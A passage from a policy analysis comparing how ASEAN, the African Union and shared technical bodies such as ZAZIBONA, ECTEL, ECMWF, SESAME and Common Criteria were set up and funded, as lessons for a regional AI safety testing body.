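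Ballogan wants to go further with a regional law that borrows from the European Union's AI Act. It would put stricter duties on riskier systems, phase those duties in and give weaker members technical help. He argues that voluntary guides cannot deal with risks that cross borders, such as disinformation and cyberattacks. He hoped that the Philippines would begin the work as chair in 2026 and that Singapore would continue it in 2027. The speaker of the Philippine House of Representatives had promised in 2024 that his country would present a regulatory framework to ASEAN in 2026, but the AI project its government pushed as chair was the declaration on small businesses.

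ASEAN's record with binding treaties only partly supports Ballogan. In 2002 its members signed an agreement on cross-border smoke from forest and peat fires. Most of the smoke came from Indonesia, which did not ratify until 2014. A year later, Indonesian fires caused one of the region's worst episodes of haze. A treaty can't do much until the country that matters most joins it, and it may not do much afterwards if no one can enforce it.

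A testing network needs a much narrower commitment than Ballogan's law. A few members would have to promise money and staff for several years, and that promise should be binding to discourage free riding. ASEAN could borrow DEFA's approach and let the willing members begin. Members would not have to accept common AI rules, so a government that prefers soft rules could sign such an agreement without changing its own laws.

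### ASEAN and the five conditions

| Condition | DEFA | Health emergencies centre | AI Safety Network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No paralysing rivalry | Yes | Partly, since three members competed to host | Yes |
| One member cannot block | Partly, since ready members can start projects first | No | Not for its budget or plan, but members can cooperate voluntarily |
| One state leads and pays | Several lead, and there is no large shared cost | No, Japan offered the money | Malaysia leads, payer unknown |
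| Secure money and staff | Depends on each government | Money offered, staffing slow | None published |
| Output each member can use at home | Expected from 2027 | Little in its first two years | None published |

The clearest difference from South Asia is that Indonesia, by far ASEAN's largest member, has no hostile rival of similar size within the bloc. Thailand and Cambodia both signed DEFA despite a damaging war between them. The contrast with SAARC supports the view that a quarrel does most harm to a regional body when it divides the largest members.

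Leadership of the network is harder to score. Malaysia is willing to lead and has offered to host the network in Kuala Lumpur, but Singapore has the testers. Singapore has also been promoting AI testing in larger forums. In September 2026 Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state, said that countries could find common ground on evaluation and incident reporting despite their different rules (Lee, 2026, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*). A few days later Singapore's foreign minister told the United Nations that countries needed common testing standards and perhaps a new international institution (CNA, 2026, *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards*). Haas's point about outside ties applies here, since Singapore has good partners outside the region.

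Singapore has a reason to act in 2027, when it will be chair and will want visible results. Teo has promised investment in shared language models, governance toolkits and training for the region. With few of its own resources, Singapore could lend the Kuala Lumpur office some experienced testers and let it use AI Verify. This would require Malaysia to accept expertise from its neighbour and Singapore to put effort into a project identified with Malaysia.

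## The African Union: strategies, slow treaties and specialised agencies

The African Union can overrule a reluctant member, which SAARC and ASEAN generally cannot, yet one of its technology treaties took almost nine years to enter into force. Its disease control agency opened a year after African leaders approved the statute, and its medicines agency falls between the two. All three projects had the same members, secretariat and voting rules, so something else must explain the difference.

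| | Malabo Convention | African Medicines Agency | Africa CDC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subject | Cybersecurity and personal data | Regulation of medicines | Disease control |
| Leaders approved the text | June 2014 | February 2019 | January 2016 |
| Ratifications needed | 15 | 15 | None |
| In legal effect | June 2023 | November 2021 | January 2016 |
| Started work | Created no agency | Named its first director-general in June 2025 | January 2017 |

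### The Malabo Convention

African leaders adopted the convention in Malabo, Equatorial Guinea. It covers electronic commerce, personal data and cybercrime. A state that joins has to pass matching laws and set up and fund an independent data protection authority. The convention has no staff or budget of its own.

Senegal ratified first, in 2016. Mauritania became the fifteenth country to ratify in May 2023, and the convention took effect the next month. Nigeria, South Africa, Egypt and Kenya, four of the continent's biggest digital markets, were not among the fifteen.

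These governments did not object to data protection itself. South Africa passed a data protection law in 2013, Kenya in 2019, Egypt in 2020 and Nigeria in 2023. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) counts 36 African countries with data protection laws and 39 with laws on cybersecurity or cybercrime. More than twice as many countries legislated on personal data as ratified the convention. The convention may have been a model for some of these laws, but European rules were also a model, and African companies that handle Europeans' data have a commercial reason to follow those rules.

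A government that already has its own law gains little from ratifying the convention, and it takes on duties that it can't easily drop later. The text also aged during the delay. It restricts decisions made purely by automated processing, but it predates ChatGPT by eight years. *From Optimism to AI Realism* (Dersso and Habu, 2026), an analysis from the Addis Ababa research organisation Amani Africa, suggests that the Union could use the convention's commitments to strengthen AI governance, though this would reach only the states that ratified.

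### The African Medicines Agency

A company that wants to sell a medicine across Africa has to apply to each country's regulator separately, and many of these regulators have too few staff to assess a new vaccine or inspect a foreign factory. The African Medicines Agency is meant to do some of this work jointly, while national regulators keep the final say on what they license.

Cameroon supplied the fifteenth ratification in October 2021, and the treaty took effect that November, 33 months after its adoption, which is quick for an African Union treaty. The Union chose Rwanda as host in July 2022, after several countries had competed to host the agency, and signed the host agreement in June 2023. The member states did not name a director-general, Delese Mimi Darko of Ghana's Food and Drugs Authority, until June 2025, 43 months after the treaty took effect. Ratification therefore accounts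 for less than half of the time between the treaty's adoption and her appointment.

Lack of money doesn't explain the wait very well either. In January 2024, when the agency had no permanent head, European governments, the European Commission and the Gates Foundation promised more than €100 million over five years for it and other African medicines regulators. Meanwhile a group of southern African regulators was already assessing medicines jointly through ZAZIBONA, an arrangement without a treaty.

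Limited membership was another weakness. By 2024 only about half of the Union's members had ratified the treaty. Nigeria and South Africa, which have two of the continent's strongest regulators, were not among the first fifteen to ratify it.

### Africa CDC

African leaders discussed a continental disease agency at a summit in Abuja in July 2013. Ebola then killed more than 11,000 people in West Africa between 2014 and 2016. The Union had no standing team to send, so it recruited several hundred volunteer health workers. Leaders endorsed the agency in January 2015 and approved its statute a year later. The Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention, or Africa CDC, opened in Addis Ababa on 31 January 2017.

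The United States signed an agreement to support the agency in April 2015, almost two years before it opened, and offered experts as well as fellowships for ten African epidemiologists. The first director, John Nkengasong, was a Cameroonian virologist who had worked for many years at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

Africa CDC built its reputation during the Covid-19 pandemic. In early February 2020 the only African laboratories that could test for the virus were in Senegal and South Africa. Africa CDC arranged training for technicians from other countries, and within about two months more than forty countries could test. In 2021 an African purchasing trust that the agency supported secured up to 400 million vaccine doses from Johnson & Johnson, and the Mastercard Foundation promised $1.3 billion to help deliver vaccines. In February 2022 African leaders gave the agency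 more autonomy, again without a treaty to ratify. In August 2024 it declared mpox a continental emergency, a day before the World Health Organization declared a global one.

Most observers consider Africa CDC a success, and it is one by the measure used here, because health ministries use what it produces. But it couldn't make up for the continent's dependence on foreign suppliers. Fewer than one African in ten was fully vaccinated against COVID-19 at the end of 2021, partly because richer countries had bought the early doses.

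### Why one agency was quicker

Part of the answer is that the Constitutive Act lets the heads of state create new organs by their own decision, so Africa CDC needed a vote but no ratifications. Ratification took nine years for the Malabo Convention and 33 months for the medicines agency, but it doesn't explain the 43 months that followed for the agency.

Covid struck while governments were ratifying the medicines treaty and probably also sped them up, but it was not enough to get them to agree on a director. Africa CDC was different because it had already been open for three years when Covid came, and its head could hire people, sign grants and talk to ministers.

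Both health agencies attracted donors, so outside money alone doesn't explain the difference between them, but its timing might. American help reached Africa CDC before it opened, when the choice was between a small office and none. The large European pledge to the medicines agency came after the treaty was in force, when the agency was waiting for its own members.

The kind of work probably matters as much as any of this. A health ministry loses nothing when it receives a warning about an outbreak. A joint medicines agency affects the authority of national regulators, even if they keep the final decision, and those regulators get part of their income from application fees. A data protection authority has to be able to investigate the government that funds it. Herbst argued that African leaders like cooperation that requires little of them, and the order in which the three projects got under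 way is consistent with his argument. It is also consistent with a simpler explanation, which is that Africa CDC had a quick legal route, an epidemic, a rich sponsor and a capable director all at once. Three cases can't show which of these it needed.

An AI testing office would resemble Africa CDC if it only warned governments about problems, such as a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice in Amharic. If its results also decided which chatbots companies may sell in 55 countries, it would face the objections that slowed the medicines agency.

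### Who pays for the Union

The African Union's annual budget was between about $600 million and $700 million from 2021 to 2025. Member states were supposed to contribute about $200 million a year, roughly a third of the total. Most of the rest came from outside partners, above all the European Union. Members' money goes mostly on salaries and running costs, while partners pay for most of the programmes, so new technical projects are usually ones that donors want.

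African leaders tried to change this at a summit in Kigali in 2016. Each state would collect a 0.2 per cent levy on eligible imports from outside Africa and pass the proceeds to the Union. The leaders wanted members to cover all of the operating budget, three-quarters of the programme budget and a quarter of the peace operations budget. By 2020 only about 17 states were applying the levy or preparing to, and some governments still pay their contributions late.

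National research budgets have also fallen short of commitments. In 2007 African leaders agreed that each country should spend 1 per cent of its national income on research and development by 2010. The continent's average is still less than half that, compared with a world average of nearly 2 per cent. Egypt has come close to the target, and South Africa spends about 0.6 per cent.

A ten-person testing office like the one costed for ASEAN, at $2 million a year, would take about 1 per cent of what members are supposed to pay the Union, or about $36,000 per country if all 55 shared the cost equally. But it would have to compete with peacekeeping and health for members' money, or find a donor and accept the donor's priorities. Relying on donors is also risky. The United States closed its aid agency, USAID, in July 2025, and African health programmes lost funding they had counted on for years.

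### The Continental AI Strategy

African foreign ministers adopted the African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) in Accra in July 2024. The Commission prepared it under its infrastructure and energy department, with technical support from UNESCO. The strategy has five focus areas and fifteen areas of action, and most of them concern development: datasets, skills, start-ups, and AI in farming, health and schools. The eleventh area of action covers safety and calls for technical standards to make AI systems safe and secure across the continent.

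The strategy's section on safety begins by defining safe and secure systems mostly in terms of computer security. Such systems keep out unauthorised people and don't leak data, and any breaches are quickly found and contained. The section also lists wider dangers, including fraud, impersonation, disinformation and military uses, but it doesn't propose testing whether a chatbot will help a user commit fraud.

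Implementation of the strategy runs from 2025 to 2030. The first phase, in 2025 and 2026, was for creating governance frameworks, national strategies, an advisory board and centres of excellence, and for raising funds. A review follows in 2027, and the second phase, with the core projects, starts only in 2028. The resource plan gives no figure. The Union and its members "will invest in and work with all partners", and member states are ultimately responsible for carrying out the strategy at home.

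The first phase ends this month. The safety promises in the strategy were few enough to check one by one.

| Promise | Latest known position |
| --- | --- |
| An expert group on AI, peace and security | Exists, with a four-year term |
| An annual conference on AI safety and security | Not among the AI meetings that the Peace and Security Council credited in April 2026 |
| A centre of excellence on AI safety and security | In April 2026 the Council asked the Commission to "explore" a general AI centre |
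| A regional fund for responsible AI | In April 2026 the Council asked the Commission to "expedite" an African fund |

The expert group is the one thing the African Union has clearly delivered. The Union's *AU Advisory Group on AI* describes the group's members as regional representatives, the Union's own departments, and partners from the United Nations and think tanks. The group reports every six months, with support from the Peace and Security Council's secretariat. It covers how AI affects peace, security and governance, including elections and military ethics. Its role is advisory, and it has no mandate to test models.

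### The Peace and Security Council's requests

The Peace and Security Council is the Union's standing body on conflict, with fifteen elected members. It has devoted three meetings to AI, in June 2024, March 2025 and April 2026. The last, on 16 April, was a meeting of ministers, and its *Communiqué* (African Union Peace and Security Council, 2026) is the fullest statement of where the Union's AI plans stood almost two years after the strategy.

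Much of the ministers' text consists of requests to the Commission. They asked for a common African position on AI, which the Commission had not yet finished, and for it to expedite an African Fund for AI that would pay for infrastructure and start-ups. They also directed it to explore an African Centre of Excellence on Artificial Intelligence for research, policy coordination and training. The requests for the fund and the centre both include the words "following due process", and that process can take a long time in a body that depends on donors.

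The request for a centre is a step back from the strategy in one respect. The strategy would have designated a centre of excellence for AI safety and security, presumably an existing institution, which takes little more than a decision. A new centre for AI in general needs a host, a budget and staff, and safety would be one subject among many. Model testing is also missing from the list of things the fund would pay for.

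Dersso and Habu see progress in the meeting. They write that the Council was enthusiastic about AI in 2024 and has since become more realistic about its risks. They want it to do more on autonomous weapons, data centres' use of electricity and water, jobs and human rights. They also warn that several parts of the Union are making AI policy separately.

The warning seems justified. The strategy came from the infrastructure and energy department, while the advisory group answers to the Peace and Security Council. On 1 November 2026 the Union called on countries to include AI-driven threats in their national plans on women, peace and security (Whitehead, 2026, *African Union Calls for AI Threats and Online Abuse of Women*). These steps are sensible enough, but none of them makes anyone responsible for finding out what the models do.

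### An AI council outside the Union

Africa also has an AI council, which the Union doesn't run. Smart Africa, an alliance of 40 African countries based in Kigali, initiated the Africa AI Council, and a summit there endorsed it in April 2025. The summit's declaration promised an Africa AI Fund of $60 billion. It is unclear whether this is the fund that the Peace and Security Council wanted to expedite a year later. Segun and colleagues found little about safety in the declaration.

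Brookings' *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* proposed that the new council convene a temporary working group on safety and then set up a permanent regional task force. The council has since formed six working groups, on infrastructure, data, talent, markets, investment and governance. Safety has no group of its own, though it could come under governance.

The council is at least active. On 1 December 2026 Smart Africa and the Digital Impact Alliance launched a network of officials, researchers and companies to help the six groups, according to Africapreneurs' *Smart Africa and DIAL Launch the AI Leaders Collective* (2026). Participants will work in short sprints on one question at a time, though the announcement gave no dates for the first sprints. The format would work well for a working group that asked, for example, which chatbots refuse to write scam messages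 in Hausa.

### The African agenda for AI safety

Segun and colleagues, a group of 25 researchers and practitioners, many of them at African institutions, surveyed AI risks in Africa and counted the steps governments were taking to address them. The risks include mobile-money scams in Ghana in which criminals use deepfakes to impersonate relatives, and false audio clips that spread during Kenya's 2022 election.

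The count comes from the first edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI, which covered 138 countries and 19 areas of policy. For each country, researchers looked for evidence of government frameworks, government actions, and work by organisations outside government. Africa had the lowest average score of any region for safety, accuracy and reliability. In that area, 11 of 41 African countries had evidence of at least one of the three, which gives the paper's figure of 26.8 per cent. Only Kenya had evidence of all three.

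The paper's abstract describes this figure as the share of states with "concrete activity", but the standard for inclusion was low. A country could be counted among the 11 without having tested a model. Part of the evidence for Kenya was a passage in its Digital Masterplan about the need for a future national AI plan that would ensure safety. The paper also states that no African country had a dedicated AI safety institute or office in 2025. Kenya belonged to the International Network and took part in its joint tests without one.

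The data are also old, since researchers collected them between November 2021 and November 2023, before the continental strategy and South Africa's draft AI policy, which has a section on safety. The index left out 14 of the Union's 55 members, and if none of them had done anything either, the share would be 20 per cent.

The paper proposes five measures. The most ambitious is an African AI Safety Institute, which would test AI models developed in Africa, study the risks in the region, advise governments and try to obtain enough computing power to evaluate the most advanced foreign models. Another is a set of tests in more than 25 African languages, linked to an early-warning system for deepfakes and disinformation. A third is a yearly African Union forum on AI safety, with a mandate of at least ten years, which could negotiate with technology companies for all 55 members. The other two are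 a policy approach based on human rights and a campaign to improve public understanding of AI.

Of these, the language tests and the forum's bargaining role are the most useful for a small state. Most Africans who use a chatbot use a foreign one, so an institute that tested mainly African models would miss much of the risk. A company would also find it harder to ignore a request from 55 governments than one from Togo or Lesotho alone.

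The paper doesn't say where the institute would be, what it would cost, who would pay, or whether it would belong to the Union or to a group of willing states. The medicines agency took more than three years to settle these questions, even with a treaty already in force.

Security would also be a concern. Segun and colleagues recall a 2020 report that accused China of eavesdropping on the Union's headquarters in Addis Ababa, which China denied. A developer considering sharing an unreleased model with a continental institute would want to know whose building and equipment the institute would use.

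### What has changed since the paper

*Africa's AI ambitions outpace regulation, new global index warns* (2026), from the Moroccan news site Le360, reports that Africa is still the lowest-scoring region in the index's second edition, with an average of 21.79 out of 100 against 35 worldwide. Côte d'Ivoire, Ethiopia, Libya, Morocco and Nigeria had recently adopted new measures on AI safety. Fully binding law covered fewer than 5 per cent of the African indicators, and nearly 80 per cent had no legal framework.

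The five countries cannot simply be added to the earlier eleven to make 16 of 41, or 39 per cent, because some of the five may already have been among the eleven. The Global Center on AI Governance, the South African research centre that produces the index, also revised the measurement framework between the two editions, according to its *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026). TechCabal reports an 83 per cent rise since the first edition in the responsible-AI topics that developing countries' national frameworks cover, but the rise started from a low base, and most of the frameworks are non-binding.

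The African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security, which opened in November 2025, is the nearest thing to the proposed institute. It is a research laboratory at the University of Cape Town, run by the university and the Global Center on AI Governance. Canada's International Development Research Centre and Britain's foreign ministry fund it, according to AI4D's *Launch of the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security* (2025). The hub teaches, does technical research and works with community groups to record the harms AI does to women and girls. It needed no treaty ratifications and has funding for several years, which few African projects in this field have. But it has no mandate from any African government, so no ministry is obliged to read its findings.

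National bodies are also growing. Rwanda approved a National AI Agency in June 2026, as Whitehead (2026) reported in *Rwanda Approves National AI Agency*. The headline calls this a first for Africa, but Ethiopia already has an Artificial Intelligence Institute, whose director-general briefed the Peace and Security Council in April 2026. The Council encouraged a network of such national centres, which would be more limited than a continental institute but could start sooner.

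### The African Union and the five conditions

| Condition | Malabo Convention | African Medicines Agency | Africa CDC | AI safety plans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No paralysing rivalry | Yes | Yes, though several states competed to host | Yes | Yes so far |
| One member cannot block | Yes, but 15 had to ratify | Yes, but 15 had to ratify | Yes | Yes |
| One state leads and pays | No | Rwanda hosts, donors pay | No African state, but the United States helped early | Ethiopia leads, nobody pays |
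| Secure money and staff | Left to each state | Money promised, no head until 2025 | Good staff, money from donors | Only at the Cape Town hub |
| Output each member can use at home | Partly, as most states wrote their own laws | None of its own by mid-2025 | Yes | None yet |

Africa CDC does not fit the list of conditions neatly, because it succeeded without an African state that led and paid. An outside government, and later a private foundation, took on part of that role. Perhaps the condition should require only that somebody leads and pays. That arrangement, however, makes the agency's future depend on politics in Washington or on a foundation's board.

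The second condition is weaker than the analysis of vetoes suggested. No single member could block any of the three projects, but two were still slow because a state that can't veto a treaty can decline to ratify it. Majority voting therefore helps most when the vote itself creates the agency.

Leadership on AI is unsettled. In February 2026 the Union's heads of state named Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, as their champion for AI and digital health. Rwanda hosts Smart Africa, Kenya has the seat in the International Network, and the Cape Town hub is in South Africa. None of the four countries has offered to pay for a continental testing body. Competition between them would be manageable, since they could divide the work by language or by risk. It may be harder to win Egypt's support for an Ethiopian champion, because the two governments have quarrelled for more than a decade over Ethiopia's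 dam on the Nile.

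## Shared technical bodies that worked, and one that failed

Four southern African regulators began assessing medicines together, without a treaty, almost twelve years before the African Medicines Agency had a director-general. Their scheme, ZAZIBONA, is still running, as are a shared telecoms authority in the eastern Caribbean, a European weather centre, a physics laboratory in Jordan and an arrangement for recognising other countries' computer security certificates. Looking only at survivors would be misleading, because bodies that failed may have had the same features. The European Launcher Development Organisation (ELDO) resembled the successful bodies in several ways, but none of its rockets reached orbit.

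### ZAZIBONA

ZaZiBoNa takes its name from the first two letters of Zambia, Zimbabwe, Botswana and Namibia. In 2013 the four countries' medicines regulators all had long backlogs, too little money and trouble keeping staff, according to *Evaluating the Success of ZaZiBoNa* (Sithole, Mahlangu and colleagues, 2020). The heads of the agencies agreed to share the work of assessing medicines, and their assessors first met in Windhoek that October. The health ministers of the Southern African Development Community (SADC), a regional body with sixteen members, endorsed the scheme a year later, when it was already running.

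Work-sharing means dividing one assessment among several national agencies, each of which then uses the common result. Under the original ZAZIBONA procedure, a company applied to every country where it wanted to sell a medicine, paid each one its usual fee and asked for a joint review. At least two of the countries receiving the application had to be able to do assessments. One country's regulator wrote the first review, a second country's checked it, and the World Health Organization checked the quality of both reports. Assessors from all the active countries then discussed the medicine at a quarterly session and agreed on a recommendation. Each regulator decided for itself whether to follow it.

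The members gave up very little. They kept their fees and the final decision, and Sithole and colleagues think this is why countries joined quickly. Since no country has to accept a recommendation, none needs a veto. Countries take turns hosting the sessions, and the host pays for the meeting. Manufacturers pay for inspections of their factories. Zimbabwe's regulator lends the coordinators, and donors such as the World Bank and the Gates Foundation have helped pay for the rest.

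By October 2019 the scheme had considered 289 products and finished with 203 of them. It recommended 56 per cent of the finished ones and rejected 20 per cent, and the companies withdrew the rest. Nearly all the products (95 per cent) were generics, copies of medicines that regulators already knew well. The count had reached 333 by December 2021 (Sithole, Mahlangu and colleagues, 2022, *Regulatory Authority Evaluation of the Effectiveness and Efficiency of the ZaZiBoNa Collaborative*) and more than 350 after ten years (SADC, 2024). If these counts are comparable, the pace fell from about 48 products a year before late 2019 to about 20 a year over the next two years. Covid probably explains some of the fall, but four of the nine active regulators complained that companies were sending too few applications.

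Speed is harder to judge. ZAZIBONA's target is a median of nine months to a recommendation, which it met every year from 2014 to 2019 except 2018, when the median was 18 months. The overall median had risen to 12 months by the 2022 study. None of these figures includes the time national regulators take before and after the joint assessment.

A 2025 evaluation by Dube-Mwedzi and Suleman, summarised in Medical Brief's *SADC harmonised medicines regulatory initiative a lesson for Africa*, found that by June 2022 seven regulators had registered 152 of the 235 products assessed in the first five years. That 65 per cent understates how often they followed the recommendations, because some of the 235 products had received a negative one. Registration took a median of five months after the recommendation, against a target of three. Adding the 12 months before the recommendation gives about 17 months,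 although medians from different periods don't strictly add up. By comparison, some members' own procedures took more than 650 days, or about 21 months, in 2020.

So the joint route is probably faster than the slowest national procedures but may not be faster than the others. Only two of the nine regulators told Sithole and colleagues in 2021 that joint assessment led to quicker approvals, though all nine valued the training and the exchange of information. These two studies are not fully independent of the scheme, because their first author worked for the Zimbabwean regulator that coordinates it.

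Each joint recommendation cost only $2,768. At that price, recommendations on all 235 products would have cost about $650,000, roughly four months of the budget estimated earlier for a ten-person ASEAN AI testing office.

The regulators have since changed the procedure. In 2022 they proposed a more centralised process with a fee for each application (SAHPRA, South Africa's regulator, *Proposal to Applicants for Dossier Processing Fee*, 2022). Botswana now asks companies to get a positive ZAZIBONA recommendation before they apply nationally, and promises an answer within 90 days of that application (BOMRA, *Guideline on Submission of Applications for Registration of ZAZIBONA Collaborative Procedure*, 2025). SAHPRA also relies on the new centralised procedure (SAHPRA, 2026). Countries have therefore handed over more of the work, but only after about a decade of doing it together, and they still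 make the final decision.

Copying the design doesn't guarantee the result. The same four countries, with South Africa and Malawi, set up a version for animal medicines and opened a pilot in 2022. *Veterinary medicinal product regulation in sub-Saharan Africa* reports that it stalled because the agencies had too few assessors and no money for meetings, though it has since resumed. The two versions are unusually easy to compare because both had ministers' endorsement, and the region, most of the members and the procedure were much the same. The obvious difference was money and staff.

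Other African regions have tried variations. Sithole, Ngum and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of Three Regional Medicines Regulatory Harmonisation Initiatives in Africa*, describe how the East African Community first sent assessors to Copenhagen to work alongside the World Health Organization, then stopped because this was unsustainable. In West Africa, seven countries assess medicines and all fifteen in the scheme can base decisions on the results. All three regions named the lack of a binding legal framework as a major problem. Starting without one made ZAZIBONA easier to set up, but it also means nobody can make a slow regulator act on a recommendation.

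### ECTEL

Dominica, Grenada, Saint Kitts and Nevis, Saint Lucia, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines together have about half a million people. A British company, Cable & Wireless, ran their telephone networks as monopolies, and each government had few specialists who could negotiate with it. On 4 May 2000 the five countries signed a treaty to create the Eastern Caribbean Telecommunications Authority (ECTEL), according to the World Bank's *Eastern Caribbean Telecommunications Authority (ECTEL)*. Its headquarters are in Saint Lucia.

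The *Treaty Establishing the Eastern Caribbean Telecommunications Authority* (Saint Lucia's official text, Attorney General's Chambers, 2023) sets a stronger decision rule for everyday business than any of the three large regional bodies has. The five telecoms ministers decide by majority vote, with the chair, which rotates every year, breaking ties, so no single country can block the other four.

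The vote has limited reach because ECTEL mostly makes recommendations. It drafts regulations, licence terms, technical standards and fees, and it keeps a common plan for radio frequencies. Each state has its own telecoms commission, and its parliament has to pass the laws. But the treaty obliges members to take "all appropriate measures" to carry out ECTEL's recommendations, so they gave up more autonomy than ZAZIBONA's members did.

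ECTEL draws income from fees, including licence application fees, and the treaty gives the ministers control over its charges. The ministers also approve a joint budget for ECTEL and the national commissions, as the Vincentian newspaper Searchlight (2023) reported. An authority funded by industry fees doesn't have to wait for five finance ministries to pay their shares, but it may become reluctant to cut those fees.

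The clearest result is competition. Governments ended the monopolies in the early 2000s and rival mobile companies moved in, though prices were falling in many countries at the time, so ECTEL can't take all the credit. It has been much slower at work that requires each of the five states to pass a law. Searchlight (2022) covered an anniversary lecture on an electronic communications bill meant to update the rules of 2000, and ministers were still getting updates on the bill's progress in each country the next year. Almost 25 years after the treaty, ECTEL told bidding consultants in its *Response to Query 1 RFP Review the Spectrum Management Framework and Fees* (2025) that it wanted to harmonise the five states' fees for radio frequencies.

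But ECTEL keeps working. Its ministers held their 49th meeting in February 2026, according to Nevis Pages' *Council of Ministers Reaffirms ECTEL's Role in Safeguarding Consumers Amid Emerging Technologies* (2026). They have met almost twice a year on average, far more often than SAARC's leaders ever did.

### The European weather centre

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) predicts the weather up to about two weeks ahead. In the early 1970s, few national weather services could afford the computers this needed. According to the preamble of its founding convention, reprinted in the Dutch treaty series (Tractatenblad, *Amendments to the Convention establishing the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts*, 2006), countries pooled money because the task required resources far beyond what was normally practical for one country.

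ECMWF's first director, Aksel Wiin-Nielsen, started work in January 1974, almost two years before the convention took effect on 1 November 1975. Tiki-Toki's *ECMWF History* lists the thirteen states that had ratified it by then as Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, West Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and Yugoslavia. The African Medicines Agency, by contrast, had its treaty long before it had a director.

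Copernical, a space industry site, explains that ECMWF members pay according to their national income. A small country therefore pays little but gets the same forecasts as Germany. ECMWF now has 23 full members and 11 co-operating states, and employs about 360 people.

Its voting rule addresses rich states' dislike of one country, one vote. For a range of decisions, the council needs two-thirds of the members, and those members must also provide at least two-thirds of the budget, according to a UK government document. Sixteen of the 23 members would be enough votes, but the proposal would still fail if those sixteen paid only half the budget. This stops small states from spending the big states' money and big states from acting alone. Germany, the largest economy among the members, contributes well under a third of the budget, so it can't block a decision by itself.

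ECMWF has its headquarters in Reading, England. It had been forecasting for four decades before it put its supercomputers in Bologna and opened offices in Bonn, so three countries now share the benefits of hosting. ASEAN, by contrast, split its health centre among three countries before the centre had done any work. All ECMWF members, including the hosts, accept some limits on their authority by exempting it from direct taxes and giving it immunity from their courts. ECMWF explains that this prevents any member from profiting from money the others have paid in.

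National weather services still issue their own forecasts and warnings. They send representatives to the council, so the people who run the centre also use its forecasts. They can check those forecasts against the weather every day. Since the centre began daily forecasts in 1979, useful forecasts have reached about one day further ahead each decade, though part of that gain comes from better satellites and faster computers.

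The centre also rewards members without keeping much secret. According to an older description on University Positions, members could use a quarter of its computing capacity for their own work, and businesses could buy its forecast data. The centre has since made far more of the data free to everyone. Members have kept paying, perhaps because they also get computing time and a say in what the centre does next.

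### SESAME

SESAME is a synchrotron, a machine that produces very bright X-rays for studying anything from proteins to ancient manuscripts. Jordan provided the site, Germany donated an old machine as a starting point, and UNESCO sponsored the organisation, which formally came into being in 2004. By 2015 it had nine members, according to the European Commission's *Observer status for the EU in the International Centre for Synchrotron-light* (2015): Bahrain, Cyprus, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Jordan, Pakistan, Palestine and Turkey. Bahrain has since left.

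SESAME, a shared X-ray research facility, exists despite rivalries among its members. Iran and Pakistan don't recognise Israel, and Turkey doesn't recognise Cyprus. SESAME's founders modelled it on CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, where each member has one vote and a simple majority settles most questions. Members gave up very little beyond money, because sending researchers to use an X-ray machine did not require them to concede anything on borders or recognition.

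A funding shortfall nearly stopped SESAME. Lucibella reported for the American Physical Society that the project was short of $35 million and that Israel would give $1 million a year for five years if four other members did the same. A conditional promise like this reduces the free-rider problem, because a state risks little by pledging first. In March 2012 Iran, Israel, Jordan and Turkey each agreed to contribute $5 million, and the European Union added €5 million, according to EUbusiness. Israel therefore took part with three other members paying instead of four. The deal survived the assassination of two members of SESAME's Iranian delegation, according to Physics Today's *SESAME participants put politics aside to fund synchrotron* (2012).

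SESAME opened to researchers in 2017, thirteen years after its founding. It hosts about 1,100 research projects from 48 countries, according to Petra, Jordan's state news agency. That figure measures use but not the quality of the science, and much of the use comes from outside the membership. Israel and Iran fought directly in June 2025, yet ESRF, a synchrotron in Grenoble that has hosted SESAME's council, still lists both as SESAME members.

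Unlike SAARC, SESAME can make decisions without a meeting of presidents. The rivals' scientists sit on its council, the laboratory is in a country that has diplomatic relations with Israel and with its Arab neighbours, and outsiders have a reason to keep it open as a symbol of peace. Majority voting also lets the other members carry on if a hostile member leaves or refuses to cooperate. Each of these features could help a testing body in South Asia, but a thirteen-year wait like SESAME's would be disastrous for one that tests AI.

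### Common Criteria

A government buying a firewall wants to know whether it is secure, and the seller doesn't want to pay for a new test in every country. The Common Criteria are shared rules for such tests. In 1998, Canada, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States signed the first arrangement for mutual recognition of certificates, meaning that each state accepts another's test or certificate without repeating it.

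Under the Common Criteria arrangement, a developer pays an approved laboratory to test its product, and a national authority issues the certificate. Authorising members issue certificates, while consuming members only promise to recognise them, according to Common Criteria India's *International Partners*. Cyprus joined as a consuming member in July 2025, according to its Digital Security Authority. Consuming membership is close to free riding for a small state, but nobody minds because the developer has already paid for the test and gains another market.

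The arrangement has no host country, needs little shared money, and is run by a management committee of its members. Members gave up the right to insist on repeating another member's test, except for national security reasons. This is a bigger concession than ZAZIBONA asks for, and they have limited it accordingly. Evaluation assurance levels, which run from 1 to 7, describe how thoroughly a laboratory examined a product. According to Common Criteria's *Certified Products*, members now recognise certificates up to level 2, or up to level 4 if the laboratory used requirements that the members developed together for that type of product. Until 2014 they recognised certificates up to level 4 for all products, but they cut this back because they wanted results that different laboratories could reproduce.

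Checa's *Common Criteria Statistics 2024* counts 382 certificates issued that year, 88 fewer than the record set in 2023. sec-certs' *Common Criteria*, a public database, holds almost 7,000 records. But the number of certificates doesn't measure security, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Common Criteria* warns buyers not to treat a certificate as the only evidence of risk. The developer also chooses and pays the laboratory, which gives the laboratory a reason to please the developer.

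The European Union has now built its own scheme on the same criteria. Its members' national schemes have been unable to issue new certificates since the start of March 2026, according to *One year of EUCC* by the certification company atsec. Regional rules can therefore overlap with a worldwide arrangement, and an AI testing agreement among a few states might face the same problem once larger blocs write their own rules.

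### The rocket organisation that failed

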